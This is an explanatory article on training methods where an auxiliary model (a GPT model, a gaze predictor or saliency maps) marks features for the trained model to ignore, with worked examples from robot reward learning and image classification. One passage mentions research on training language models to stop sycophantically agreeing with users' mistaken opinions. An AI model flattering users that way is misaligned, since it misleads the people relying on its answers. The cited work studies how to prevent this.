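# Letting an auxiliary model define what the trained model should ignore

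## How one model can tell another what to ignore

A machine-learning model learns by adjusting internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Much of the information in those examples is irrelevant to the task. A photograph of a bird also shows the ground behind it, and a website comment has a length and a style as well as a meaning. In ordinary training, the fitting procedure alone determines which of these features the model uses. Some training schemes add a second model, called the auxiliary model, whose output helps determine which inputs, words, pixels or differences the trained model should ignore. The auxiliary model is usually frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while the trained model learns.

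### Why developers delegate the choice

Training data rarely show which features matter. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) demonstrated this by adding a small grey square to a corner of every image in a standard collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images because it had learned to rely on the square. Nothing in the training images discouraged this, since the shade and the shape of the digit both led to the right answer. The shade is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the training data but does not determine it.

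Spurious features turn up in real data too. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. The ink would be missing in a clinic that ran the classifier before a doctor had judged the lesion. Robots that learn from human demonstrations face a similar ambiguity. An arm that carries a mug in a curve past a laptop may be avoiding the laptop or staying close to a person. The demonstration alone does not show which, as Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) note in *Masked IRL*.

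A person who knows the task can usually point to the grey square or the ink at once, but would have to do so many times. Ross and colleagues had to mark about a thousand examples, 5% of a set of 25-pixel toy images, to move a network from one accurate rule to another, although 50 were enough once they put marked examples into every training batch. Language models train on billions of words, and a fixed list of forbidden words would not work, because "virus" belongs to medicine in one sentence and to computer security in the next. The components inside a model are no easier to sort by hand. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes an attempt to remove background and location cues from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The last four layers alone held 4,096 components, too many for anyone to inspect, so the language model GPT-5-mini scored each component's description from 1 to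 5 for its relation to background or location. The procedure then set every component with a score of 3 or more to zero.

A common compromise is to ask people about a small sample and let a model extend their judgments. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) collects human annotations on a fraction of the training set, fits a feature predictor to them, and then trains the final model to be invariant to whatever features the predictor labels spurious, meaning that its output stays the same when those features change. This saves a lot of labour, but any consistent mistake in the predictor now affects the whole dataset. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but systematic errors on a particular kind of input or difference do not.

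### How the instruction reaches the trained model

The bluntest method is an input mask, a rule that deletes or blanks parts of the input before it reaches the trained model. Developers have used input masks to cut the backgrounds out of photographs and to strip words such as "gay" from comments before a toxicity classifier processes them. The trained model cannot directly recover what the mask removes, even if that information would have been useful.

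A loss mask lets the model see all the data but excludes the marked parts from the training loss. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use one to keep a language model from learning medicine. *Rho-1* (2024) uses one to train only on the words that a reference model predicts much better than the model in training does.

Other schemes use the auxiliary model to sort the examples into groups. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) uses pictures in which land birds mostly appear on land and water birds mostly appear on water. A fixed reference classifier relies on the background, and the method uses that bias to split the pictures roughly into those where bird and background match and those where they don't. The final model must then predict well by the same rule in both groups. That rule can't depend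 on the background, because the link between background and kind of bird reverses between the groups. The grouping thus determines what the final model should ignore, without the auxiliary model having to identify the feature explicitly. Hand-made group labels would serve the same purpose, but they are often unavailable.

The auxiliary model can also supply the scores or targets that the trained model has to match. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind ChatGPT. Lambert (2025) describes it in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to fit a reward model, which scores behaviour so that another model can be trained on the scores. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, score them with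 the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. The model being trained to get high scores is called the policy.

This arrangement also saves human effort. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots, tasks that can take thousands of hours of experience. People compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and their feedback covered less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. The reward model scored the rest. It was not frozen, and new comparisons kept updating it while the policy trained. A reward model doesn't need an explicit list of features for the policy to ignore. If two answers differ only in a way that doesn't change the score, training favors neither.

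A model can also supply the training targets. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried to stop language models from agreeing with users' mistaken opinions. They recorded a model's answer to a plain question, added a user's opinion to the question, and trained the model to give the recorded answer anyway. They chose the cue to ignore, but the target came from the model's own initial weights. This method saves the work of writing an answer key, but if the model answers the plain question wrongly, it is trained to repeat the mistake.

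### The invariance penalty

Between deleting a feature and leaving it alone lies the invariance penalty, a term in the training loss that grows when the output changes with a feature marked irrelevant. The loss is the number that training tries to make small. In its general form:

total loss = task loss + λ × (average change in output when a feature marked irrelevant is perturbed)

In each training step, the procedure runs the model on an example, alters a feature the auxiliary model has marked irrelevant, runs the model again, and measures how far the output moved. It adds that distance, multiplied by λ, to the ordinary error on the example, and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum. At λ = 0 the auxiliary model has no influence. As λ grows, any use of the marked feature adds a larger penalty, and for very large λ the effect approaches that of deleting the feature.

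Versions differ in how they measure the change. Hwang and colleagues add random noise to one variable at a time and measure the absolute change in a robot's reward. Ross and colleagues instead penalise the square of the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with the input. The two approaches are closely related. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) adds noise in proportion to how suspect each internal dimension looks, and shows analytically that this includes a gradient penalty on the same dimensions. Irpan and colleagues also try comparing the model's internal activations, rather than its outputs, with and without the user's opinion.

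Ross and colleagues chose a penalty over deletion because relevance marks "may be imprecise even if they are human-provided". A penalty lets the trained model keep using a marked feature if doing so reduces the task loss by more than it adds to the penalty. The protection this gives against a bad mark depends on λ, which the developer has to set, usually without knowing how many marks are bad.

### Two kinds of error

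If the auxiliary model marks an irrelevant feature as relevant, the trained model may rely on it, as it might have without the auxiliary model. The opposite mistake, marking a relevant feature as irrelevant, creates a new problem because the trained model learns to ignore a feature that ordinary training could have used.

In a driving example from Ghosal and colleagues, the speed of a car in the next lane is usually a poor guide, since its driver may be running a red light or slowing for a turn. At a crosswalk, however, that car's braking may be the only evidence of a pedestrian hidden from view. Marking the car's speed as always relevant or always irrelevant will therefore be wrong in some situations. Sometimes a feature matters but the data misrepresent its effect. Ross and colleagues describe a hospital model that learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of readmission among pneumonia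 patients, because patients with asthma had received better care. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous. If the auxiliary model keeps asthma as a feature, the trained model still learns the false association, but if it drops asthma, the trained model loses a real risk factor.

A mask that removes only some of the spurious features can make the model rely more on the ones it keeps, so those can do more harm than they would have with no mask. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, trained networks to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing lipstick. When they removed hair colour, a spurious feature, the network became more sensitive to earrings, which are also spurious.

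Khani and Liang also found that removing a feature correctly marked as spurious can reduce accuracy. In one of their examples, the target is 2·z1 + 2·z2, and a spurious feature s equals z1 + α·z2, so it adds no information to z1 and z2. The model trains on a single example in which z1 is 1 and z2 is 0. Without s, the smallest weights that fit are 2 on z1 and 0 on z2. With s, they are 1 on z1 and 1 on s, which gives z2 an effective weight of α. The true weight is 2, so removing s increases the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. The effect depends on gaps in the training data, which here include no example where z2 is nonzero.

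If a model is strictly invariant to a feature it needs, making the model larger does not fix the resulting errors. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved this in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* for networks whose invariance is set by their design rather than by an auxiliary model. For example, a digit classifier whose output stays the same when an image is rotated by 180 degrees must give a 6 and the matching 9 the same label. It does best by labelling both as the more common of the two, which gets the other wrong. If the two images have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, the error rate is at least 0.3, however expressive the network is.

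Developers also can't count on finding a flawless rule for what to ignore. They train many image classifiers to ignore any change smaller than a certain distance. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a distance measure that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a measure could give each new input the label of the nearest labelled example.

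### An invented example with two features

This invented example can be solved by hand. Let y = x1 + 0.5·x2, with no noise, where both features have mean zero and variance one. The trained model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2. The auxiliary model wrongly marks x2 as irrelevant.

Suppose first that the features are independent and that the scheme penalises the squared change in output. Adding unit-variance noise to x2 moves the output by w2 times the noise, so the average squared change is w2². The expected loss is then:

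(1 − w1)² + (0.5 − w2)² + λ·w2²

The minimum is at w1 = 1 and w2 = 0.5/(1 + λ). When λ is 1, the learned w2 is 0.25, half its correct value, and when λ is 9, it is 0.05. More data doesn't help, because the invariance penalty applies to every example and so grows in proportion to the task loss. A fixed penalty on large weights, by contrast, has less effect as examples accumulate.

If the two features have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data and an input mask deletes x2, the model can use x1 as a stand-in for x2. The best weight on x1 becomes 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, and the mean squared error in training conditions is only 0.09, about 4% of the variance of y. If the correlation later disappears, the error rises to 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41, about a third of the new variance of y. The absence of x2 accounts for 0.25 of this error, and the other 0.16 comes from the excess weight on x1, a feature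 the auxiliary model had marked correctly.

A penalty on the same correlated data gives a milder version of the same fault:

| Treatment of x2 | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Error at correlation 0.8 | Error at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 1.29 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Penalty, λ = 9 | 1.38 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Deletion | 1.40 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

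At λ = 1 the weight on x2 is 0.13, compared with 0.25 when the features were independent. The penalty reduces the weight more when the features are correlated, because x1 can substitute for x2 and isn't penalized.

The usual check on a trained model is a held-out test, which uses examples set aside from the same source as the training data. Here those examples share the correlation of 0.8, so the test would give an error near 0.09, which a developer might well accept. Giving up a truly spurious feature also tends to reduce held-out accuracy slightly, so a small loss doesn't show whether the mark was right. D'Amour and colleagues argue more generally that such tests don't reveal which features a model relies on. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, in applications from medical imaging to language processing. The models scored alike on held-out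 data but diverged on tests of specific behaviour.

Tramèr and colleagues measured how much a rule for what to ignore can differ from human judgment, using a distance limit instead of an auxiliary model. Their digit classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep giving the correct label on 87% of the test images, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 of the full brightness range. They then altered images by hand, within that limit, to make human judges see a different digit. The classifier agreed with the judges on 12% of the altered images, no better than chance.

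## A language model picks which variables a robot's reward may use

The example of a robot arm carrying a mug in a curve past a laptop comes from Masked IRL, a method by Hwang and colleagues. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for a reward function (a rule for scoring situations) that would give a person's demonstrations high scores. The robot then chooses the movements that score highest under that rule.

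An instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" clarifies much of what the demonstration leaves ambiguous, because it implies that the person's position and the tilt of the mug don't matter. Masked IRL uses a language model, GPT-4o, to turn each instruction into a list of the variables that the reward may depend on. GPT-4o is the auxiliary model, and the trained model is a small network that computes the reward.

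### From an instruction to a penalty

The network receives the robot's situation as 19 numbers. Three give the gripper's position, nine its orientation, three the person's position, three the laptop's position, and one the table's height. The prompt lists these variables and asks GPT-4o to explain whether the robot needs to pay attention to each. GPT-4o then returns a mask with a 1 for every relevant variable and a 0 for every irrelevant one. For the laptop instruction, a correct mask has ones for the positions of the gripper and the laptop and zeros elsewhere.

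A bad mask can look reasonable. The paper's appendix illustrates the output format with a sample mask that keeps the gripper's two horizontal coordinates and the table's height but drops the gripper's height. The sample would be wrong for one of the example instructions beside it, "Stay close to the table surface", because the distance to the surface depends on the gripper's height.

The reward network also receives an encoding of the instruction, so one network can serve many different preferences. Its training loss has two parts. The IRL part assumes that a person chooses a path with probability proportional to e raised to the path's total reward, and it falls as the demonstrated paths become more probable. The masking part is:

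L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) · | r(s^(j), ℓ) − r(s, ℓ) |

Here r(s, ℓ) is the reward for state s under instruction ℓ, and m_j is the mask's value for variable j. The sums run over the states in a demonstration and over the 19 variables. The state s^(j) is s with noise added only to variable j, where the noise is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The factor (1 − m_j) makes the term zero for relevant variables. The full loss is L_IRL + λ·L_mask, where λ is 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

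Because the loss adds up over variables, an instruction about height above the table, which leaves 17 of the 19 irrelevant, constrains the network more than an instruction that involves all of them. *Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Language Conditioned Reward Learning*, an earlier workshop version by Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and Bobu, reported a similar pattern using a separate network for each preference. The penalty helped most when only one feature mattered to the user, and the gain shrank as that number rose to five.

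### Penalising a variable or deleting it

In the simulated task, the arm must deliver a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The simulated user may care about five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. Each feature has a weight of +1, −1 or 0, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the one in which nothing matters. Hwang and colleagues trained on 40 of these preferences and tested on 30 others after a short round of further training, repeating everything with five random seeds. Their main measure was the win rate, the share of pairs of paths in which the learned reward gave the truly better path the higher score, where guessing would give 50%.

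The experiments compared the penalty with deletion, which sets the irrelevant variables to zero. Both treatments were tested with GPT-4o's masks and with oracle masks built from the simulated user's true weights. A baseline network received the instruction but no mask. With oracle masks, both treatments beat the baseline. With GPT-4o's masks, the penalty still beat the baseline, but deletion did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. The baseline needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as the penalised network to reach comparable performance.

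Hwang and colleagues attribute the failure of deletion to masks that removed relevant variables. Such mistakes do less harm with the penalty, partly because a single network learns all the preferences. If GPT-4o drops the laptop's position for one laptop instruction in ten, the other nine still train the network to use it. This protection would disappear if GPT-4o made the same mistake on every laptop instruction.

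Deletion can also cause problems at test time. A network trained on blanked inputs needs a new mask for each new instruction, and it loses information whenever that mask is wrong. Without a mask, it receives values for variables that were set to zero in training under similar instructions. The penalised network receives all 19 numbers in both training and testing, so it needs no mask after training. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two treatments.

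For the real-robot test, two experts guided an arm by hand to record 1,200 demonstrations, two for each combination of 12 object arrangements and 50 preferences. A news article, MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*, gives the number of demonstrations as 50, but that is the number of preferences. Hwang and colleagues used each learned reward to pick one path from a test set and measured the path's regret, which is how far its true reward fell below the best available. Compared with the baseline, the penalty reduced regret by 59.4% with oracle masks and by 44.8% with GPT-4o's masks.

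GPT-4o's masks thus preserved about three quarters of the benefit of perfect ones. They still left over a third more regret than perfect masks did, 55.2% of the baseline's instead of 40.6%. The test also limited the robot to a fixed set of paths. A robot free to search for any path might find some that the learned reward overrates more badly.

### Clearer instructions and the two kinds of error

People often leave out part of an instruction, and may say "Stay away" without naming an object or "Table" without saying what to do about it. Masked IRL therefore gives GPT-5 the vague instruction, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the same two points, and prompts it for a fuller instruction that would explain why the demonstration differs from the shortest path. Hwang and colleagues tested this step on six preferences, each about staying close to or away from one object. GPT-5's suggestions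 included the right instruction 76.4% of the time.

They then scored the masks that GPT-4o produced from vague, clarified and clear instructions. Precision is the share of kept variables that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant variables that the mask keeps. The last two columns convert these rates into errors per 100 relevant variables.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 | Wrongly ignored | Wrongly kept |
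|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 | 9 | 80 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 | 12 | 37 |
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0 | 27 |

These definitions treat "relevant" as the positive class, matching the masks, where 1 means relevant. The opposite reading doesn't fit the reported results. The distance to one object involves at most six of the 19 variables (the coordinates of the gripper and the object), so at least 13 are irrelevant. If "irrelevant" were the positive class, a mask that found 91% of those 13 could include at most six mistakes, so its precision would be above 0.6, but the reported precision for vague instructions is 0.531.

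Hwang and colleagues describe clarification as improving every measure, but recall fell, which means that the masks dropped more relevant variables. F1 rose anyway because it combines the two errors with equal weight:

F1 = 2 × correctly kept / (2 × correctly kept + wrongly kept + wrongly ignored)

The F1 score is 182/(182 + 80 + 9), or 0.67, for vague instructions and 176/(176 + 37 + 12), or 0.78, for clarified ones. Clarifying the instructions left 43 fewer variables wrongly kept but three more wrongly ignored. The clarified masks would be worse, despite their higher F1, if wrongly ignoring a variable did more than about 15 times as much damage as wrongly keeping one.

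The damage was evidently less lopsided under the soft penalty. On new preferences, the penalised network trained on clarified instructions had the highest win rate, 21.4% above the baseline trained on vague ones. That result somewhat overstates the benefit of clarification, because Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5 five times and trained on the most accurate round. A developer without the correct answers couldn't tell which round that was.

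The 0.028 fall in recall may also be chance, since the standard errors of the two recall figures are 0.009 and 0.024. But GPT-5's rewriting could plausibly have caused it. Given a vague "Stay away", GPT-4o apparently keeps the variables of several objects, usually including the right one. If GPT-5 has already rewritten the instruction to name the wrong object, GPT-4o may drop the right object's variables.

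The bottom row counts somewhat against the explanation that deletion failed because the masks wrongly ignored relevant variables. With clear instructions, GPT-4o dropped no relevant variables, so deletion would have removed nothing useful. But the six preferences in this test are the easy cases. The comparison of deletion with the penalty also included the person's face, the mug's orientation, and instructions covering up to five features at once. If wrongly ignored variables did cause the failure, they were probably in those harder masks, for which Hwang and colleagues give no separate accuracy figures.

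### What the perturbation can miss

The penalty in Masked IRL measures only how the reward responds to the changes made during training. Training alters one masked variable at a time and only raises it, because the added noise lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the learned reward contains the product of two masked variables that are both zero in the demonstrations. Raising either one alone leaves the product at zero, so the penalty is zero, but raising both by 0.5 changes the reward by 0.25. The penalty would also be zero for a reward that changed only when a masked variable fell below its demonstrated value.

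The workshop version's formula also changes one variable at a time, but its pseudocode adds noise to all the masked variables together. The noise is Gaussian, so it can raise or lower values. A penalty computed this way could detect both faults.

The nine orientation numbers form a rotation matrix, whose rows must all have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. Because of these constraints, no two rotation matrices differ in exactly one entry, so adding noise to a single entry always produces a matrix that doesn't represent any possible orientation. For example, when the gripper is lined up with the axes of the room, the matrix has ones along its diagonal. Adding 0.5 to one of them gives 1.5, but no entry of a rotation matrix can exceed 1.

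The network never receives these impossible states when the robot is in use. A real turn of the gripper changes several matrix entries together, and a network that barely reacts to the impossible states may still react to the turn. For "keep the cup upright", GPT-4o is prompted to find the one entry that records how well the cup's axis lines up with the vertical. Spinning the gripper about the vertical changes several other entries but not that one, so it would be a realistic way to test whether the reward ignores the others.

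On the real robot, Hwang and colleagues also measured how much the reward varied when they added Gaussian noise to irrelevant variables. It varied much less for the penalised network than for the baseline. However, the penalty had trained the network to reduce nearly the same quantity, and a network that gave every state the same reward would get a perfect score. Detecting a wrongly ignored variable therefore requires a measure such as win rate or regret, which compares the learned reward with the true one.

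### Deleting objects from the robot's view

Earlier work had already used language models to remove irrelevant parts of a robot's input. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 whether each of 29 object types and 81 colours and textures could describe the object that the command refers to. Their program turned the pixels of matching objects into ones and everything else into zeros. The trained model then learned to imitate demonstrations from this mask alone, without receiving the command. With equal numbers of demonstrations, it succeeded more often than models trained on the full picture, and the method took users much less time than listing the relevant features by hand.

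Peng and colleagues note that the robot fails at the task if the mask lacks a necessary feature, but only needs more demonstrations if the mask includes an unnecessary one. GPT-4 made both errors. For the command to fetch a vowel with multiple colours on it, GPT-4 accepted plain yellow and plain dark green. It also rejected a red swirl pattern while accepting yellow, green and blue swirls. The researchers' answer key includes every swirl and no plain colour. They asked GPT-4 about each candidate separately, which may explain the inconsistency.

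A more cautious variant gives the model the original picture alongside the stencil, so it can still use an object that GPT-4 missed. Versions with and without the original picture both did better than ordinary imitation when the researchers changed the objects' colours or added distracting objects.

Instructions also leave out things that users take for granted. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a robot to throw away a can and wants it to steer around electronics on the way. The command doesn't mention electronics, so the mask removes a drill or a laptop from the picture, and the robot can't learn to avoid it.

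The remedy uses the demonstrations to check the mask. The program looks for pairs of demonstrations in which the masked pictures are identical but the movements clearly differ, which suggests that something outside the mask affected the person's behaviour. GPT-4 then proposes hidden preferences and assigns each a probability. If no proposal is clearly more likely than the others, the robot asks the user. In nine simulated scenarios, success rates tended to be higher than with the original method, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four. A real robot learned to avoid a laptop after demonstrations that involved only a drill. The check requires varied demonstrations, because if the drill is always in the same place, no pair will show that it matters.

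*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, by Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), describes a method that starts with too few features and adds more. The program compares the best path under the current reward with the path the person demonstrated, and prompts GPT-4o for one feature that explains the difference. GPT-4o writes code to compute the feature, and the program fits the reward again. In a mug-carrying test with the laptop in a new place, this method scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 is the best possible path. The score was 0.54 when the language model listed features from the task description alone, partly because many of them were irrelevant.

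Masked IRL's clarification step borrows this comparison of paths. In both methods, the demonstration can show that something is missing, but a language model has to name it. Peng and colleagues say their method works only where the language model's priors match what the user wants. In their simulations, they also used the true features to decide when to stop adding more, and a real robot wouldn't have that information.

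### A mask learned from the demonstrations

*TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) learns the mask without using another model to decide which variables matter. It multiplies the state s, a list of n numbers, by an n × n matrix M, and a network π chooses the robot's action from the result. Training adjusts M and π together to reduce the ordinary imitation error, ½‖π(Ms) − a‖², where a is the person's action. The weights in each row of M must add up to 1, so increasing the weight on one variable reduces the weight on the others in that row.

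They explain the mechanism with a state of two numbers. The second is a noisy copy of the first, and the person acts only on the first. Using the copy brings its noise into the robot's actions, so training favours the original. This preference weakens as the copy becomes more accurate. The row constraint doesn't force any variable out either, because n rows could each select a different variable and keep them all. In the trained masks, though, the weights on the table and the background fell close to zero.

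The method generally outperformed its competitors when the researchers changed the table and the lighting. The reported improvement is 30% or more in the abstract but about 9% in the introduction. Every method lost at least 45% of its performance in the altered simulations. Parekh and colleagues think their method's performance dropped because the mask left small weights on image features that changed drastically with the scene.

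Since M stays the same for every input, the mask fits one task, whereas Masked IRL can handle a new instruction without retraining. TransMASK avoids a language model's mistakes about relevance, but it learns what is relevant only from the demonstrations. Parekh and colleagues warn that in a small dataset irrelevant features may correlate with the person's actions by chance, and the mask will then keep them.

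## Saliency maps decide which pixels count

A language model can pick out the relevant variables in Masked IRL from a list because they have names. Pixels are unnamed, and the same pixel may show a robot's arm in one frame and the wall behind it in the next, so a scheme that hides irrelevant pixels needs a new mask for every image. Many schemes build that mask from a saliency map, which scores each pixel by how much it matters.

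Researchers obtain these scores in two ways. Gradient-based maps measure how fast a network's output changes as a pixel changes, so they describe what that network uses. Gaze-based maps predict where a person would look, using a model trained on recordings of eye movements. Neither directly measures what the task requires, since a network may rely on a spurious feature and a person may look at something irrelevant.

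### A gaze predictor chooses the patches

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency*, used a gaze predictor called EML-NET as the auxiliary model. The model they trained is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and repeatedly combines information across them. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patches. EML-NET scores each patch, and the procedure keeps the 49, 64 or 81 highest-scoring patches and blanks the rest, hiding 59% to 75% of the image. They used EML-NET unchanged for photographs, but first trained it further on radiologists' eye movements for mammograms and chest X-rays.

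The network can still pick up some of the background despite the input mask, because it adds all the original patches back in just before the last layer. The mask also applies to only about half of the training batches, chosen at random, and the finished network receives unmasked images.

The random schedule addresses a fault that Ma and colleagues acknowledge. People viewing a picture without a task tend to look at the characters rather than the scene. A predictor trained on their gaze will therefore mark much of the scene as unimportant, even when the task is to name the scene.

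Ma and colleagues varied how often the mask was applied but report no run with it always on. On mammograms, accuracy was 94.0% with the mask on in half the batches and 90.4% with it on in 80% of them. An ordinary transformer scored 91.6%, so frequent masking was slightly worse than none. But these percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 images, in which case the gap between 94.0% and 90.4% would be three images. Ma and colleagues also seem to have chosen the 50% setting using the same test images, which would slightly inflate its accuracy.

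They also compared several sources of masks, using the smallest version of the network. The table's shortcut share is the percentage of test images for which the network appeared to rely on a region unrelated to the right answer.

| Source of the mask | Mammograms: accuracy | Mammograms: shortcut share | Scenes: accuracy | Scenes: shortcut share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 91.6 | 50.0 | 95.1 | 43.4 |
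| Recorded human gaze | 94.0 | 37.5 | 95.6 | 39.3 |
| Predicted gaze, 49 patches | 94.0 | 38.3 | 94.5 | 35.9 |
| Predicted gaze, 64 patches | 94.0 | 43.4 | 94.8 | 35.1 |
| Predicted gaze, 81 patches | 91.6 | 55.9 | 94.7 | 29.9 |
| The network's own saliency map | 91.6 | 56.8 | 94.0 | 39.8 |
| Random patches | 90.4 | 54.1 | 93.2 | 42.5 |

Masking with predicted gaze lowered accuracy slightly on scenes. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the loss of useful shortcuts, such as telling a castle from a tower by the grass and sky. The mask may also have hidden relevant parts of the scene, and accuracy on similar test images can't distinguish the two explanations. Human bias alone doesn't explain the loss, because accuracy was slightly higher with recorded gaze than with no mask. Some of the loss may come from EML-NET's errors in predicting gaze.

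The shortcut share looks more favourable. It fell in all twelve comparisons across four datasets and three network sizes, while accuracy rose in nine. However, the shortcut share depends on another saliency method, Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to produce a coarse map of the image. Ma and colleagues checked whether the region Grad-CAM highlighted was related to the image's category. A network trained on the regions people look at may do well on this check even if it has lost something useful.

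### When the network's own gradients set the mask

Other schemes have no separate auxiliary model. The network being trained produces the saliency map, and the mask changes as the network learns.

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, wanted cleaner saliency maps, with less noise on pixels that don't matter. At each step, their procedure computes the gradient for every input feature, replaces the k features with the lowest gradients by random values, and runs the network again. The loss is:

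loss = classification error + λ × KL(output on the original ‖ output on the masked copy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The second term works like the invariance penalty described earlier, except that the network's current gradients determine which features it covers. The maps became sharper on images, and deleting the pixels they highlighted in handwritten digits reduced accuracy faster than after ordinary training. The gains were less consistent elsewhere, and on synthetic time series the maps of transformers mostly got slightly worse.

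Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) applied a similar penalty to robots controlled from camera images in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*. Their mask keeps the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency, or 2% in two of the tasks. They chose these percentages by inspecting example masks, so the mask depends partly on human judgment about relevance. A Q-network estimates the total future reward of taking an action in a given situation, and the penalty is the squared difference between its estimates for the full and the masked image.

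The method also blends a random photograph into each image and trains the network to predict the mask of the unaltered image. This gives the network outside information about what is relevant, because the developers have decided that the blended photograph shouldn't matter.

Bertoin and colleagues trained on five simulated tasks with a fixed background. In the hardest test, moving video replaced the background, the ground and the shadows. Their method averaged 748 on a scale that runs to about 1,000, compared with 468 for the best earlier method and about 126 for the basic learning algorithm. The masking penalty alone scored 362 and the prediction task alone scored 375, so most of the gain required both.

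The method can also fail badly. In a simulated task of inserting a peg into a box, it scored 184 in training but −72 in one of three test environments with new colours and textures. A competing method without saliency masks scored 17 there.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* that saliency-guided Q-networks highlight the right pixels in familiar images but often miss them when the scene changes. They also apply the masking penalty to altered images, using a mask computed from each one, and train the network to give the original and altered images the same value. Other parts of the method predict what happens next and keep the chosen actions consistent. The full method averaged 853 in the hard video test, compared with 747 for saliency-guided Q-networks.

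The results suggest that the masks contribute a good deal. The value-estimation part alone, which combines masks with training on altered images, scored 733, compared with 467 for SVEA, an earlier method that trains on altered images without masks. In a driving simulator, though, masking only the original images, as saliency-guided Q-networks do, was sometimes worse than no masking. At sunset on a wet road, those networks covered an average distance of 39, compared with 125 for SVEA and 271 for the new method.

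### How an early mistake can persist

A network that sets its own mask may never learn a feature it ignored at the start. The feature's low gradient puts it under the mask, and the penalty then keeps the gradient low.

The earlier example of y = x1 + 0.5·x2, with independent features, can be adapted to show when this happens. In a linear model the gradient for each feature is its weight, so the mask now blanks whichever feature has the smaller weight. The expected loss is:

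(1 − w1)² + (0.5 − w2)² + λ × (the smaller weight)²

Suppose the model has learned the correct weight for x2, w2 = 0.5, but still has w1 = 0 for x1, perhaps because x2 is easier to extract from the pixels. The penalty applies to w1, so w1 can rise only towards 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 0.5, that limit is 0.67, so w1 passes w2, the mask switches to x2, and w1 continues to 1. If λ is 3, w1 stops at 0.25 and the mask never switches. The prediction error is then 0.56, four times what it would be if the same penalty had applied to x2.

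The recovery in the first case comes from the training labels. If a spurious feature always agrees with the real one in training, both fit the labels equally well, and the penalty favours whichever has the larger weight.

Bertoin and colleagues discuss this risk and conclude that their method produces "mostly a virtuous circle". An untrained network's saliency map is close to random, so the first masks keep pixels scattered across the whole image. Because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, the scattered pixels are probably enough to estimate the reward. As the estimates improve, so do the masks. They didn't test this argument by starting training from a deliberately bad map, but their scores offer some indirect support. In the hard video test, the standard deviation across five runs was between 21 and 57 points on every task, so different random starts didn't lead to very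 different results. Every run could still make the same mistake, such as learning the same easy spurious feature first.

Ismail and colleagues report that the saliency maps of an ordinary recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, favoured the last steps even when the informative ones came earlier. Saliency guided training, a form of self-masking, removed this bias. The researchers had placed the informative features at known times in synthetic data, so using them helped the network predict the labels.

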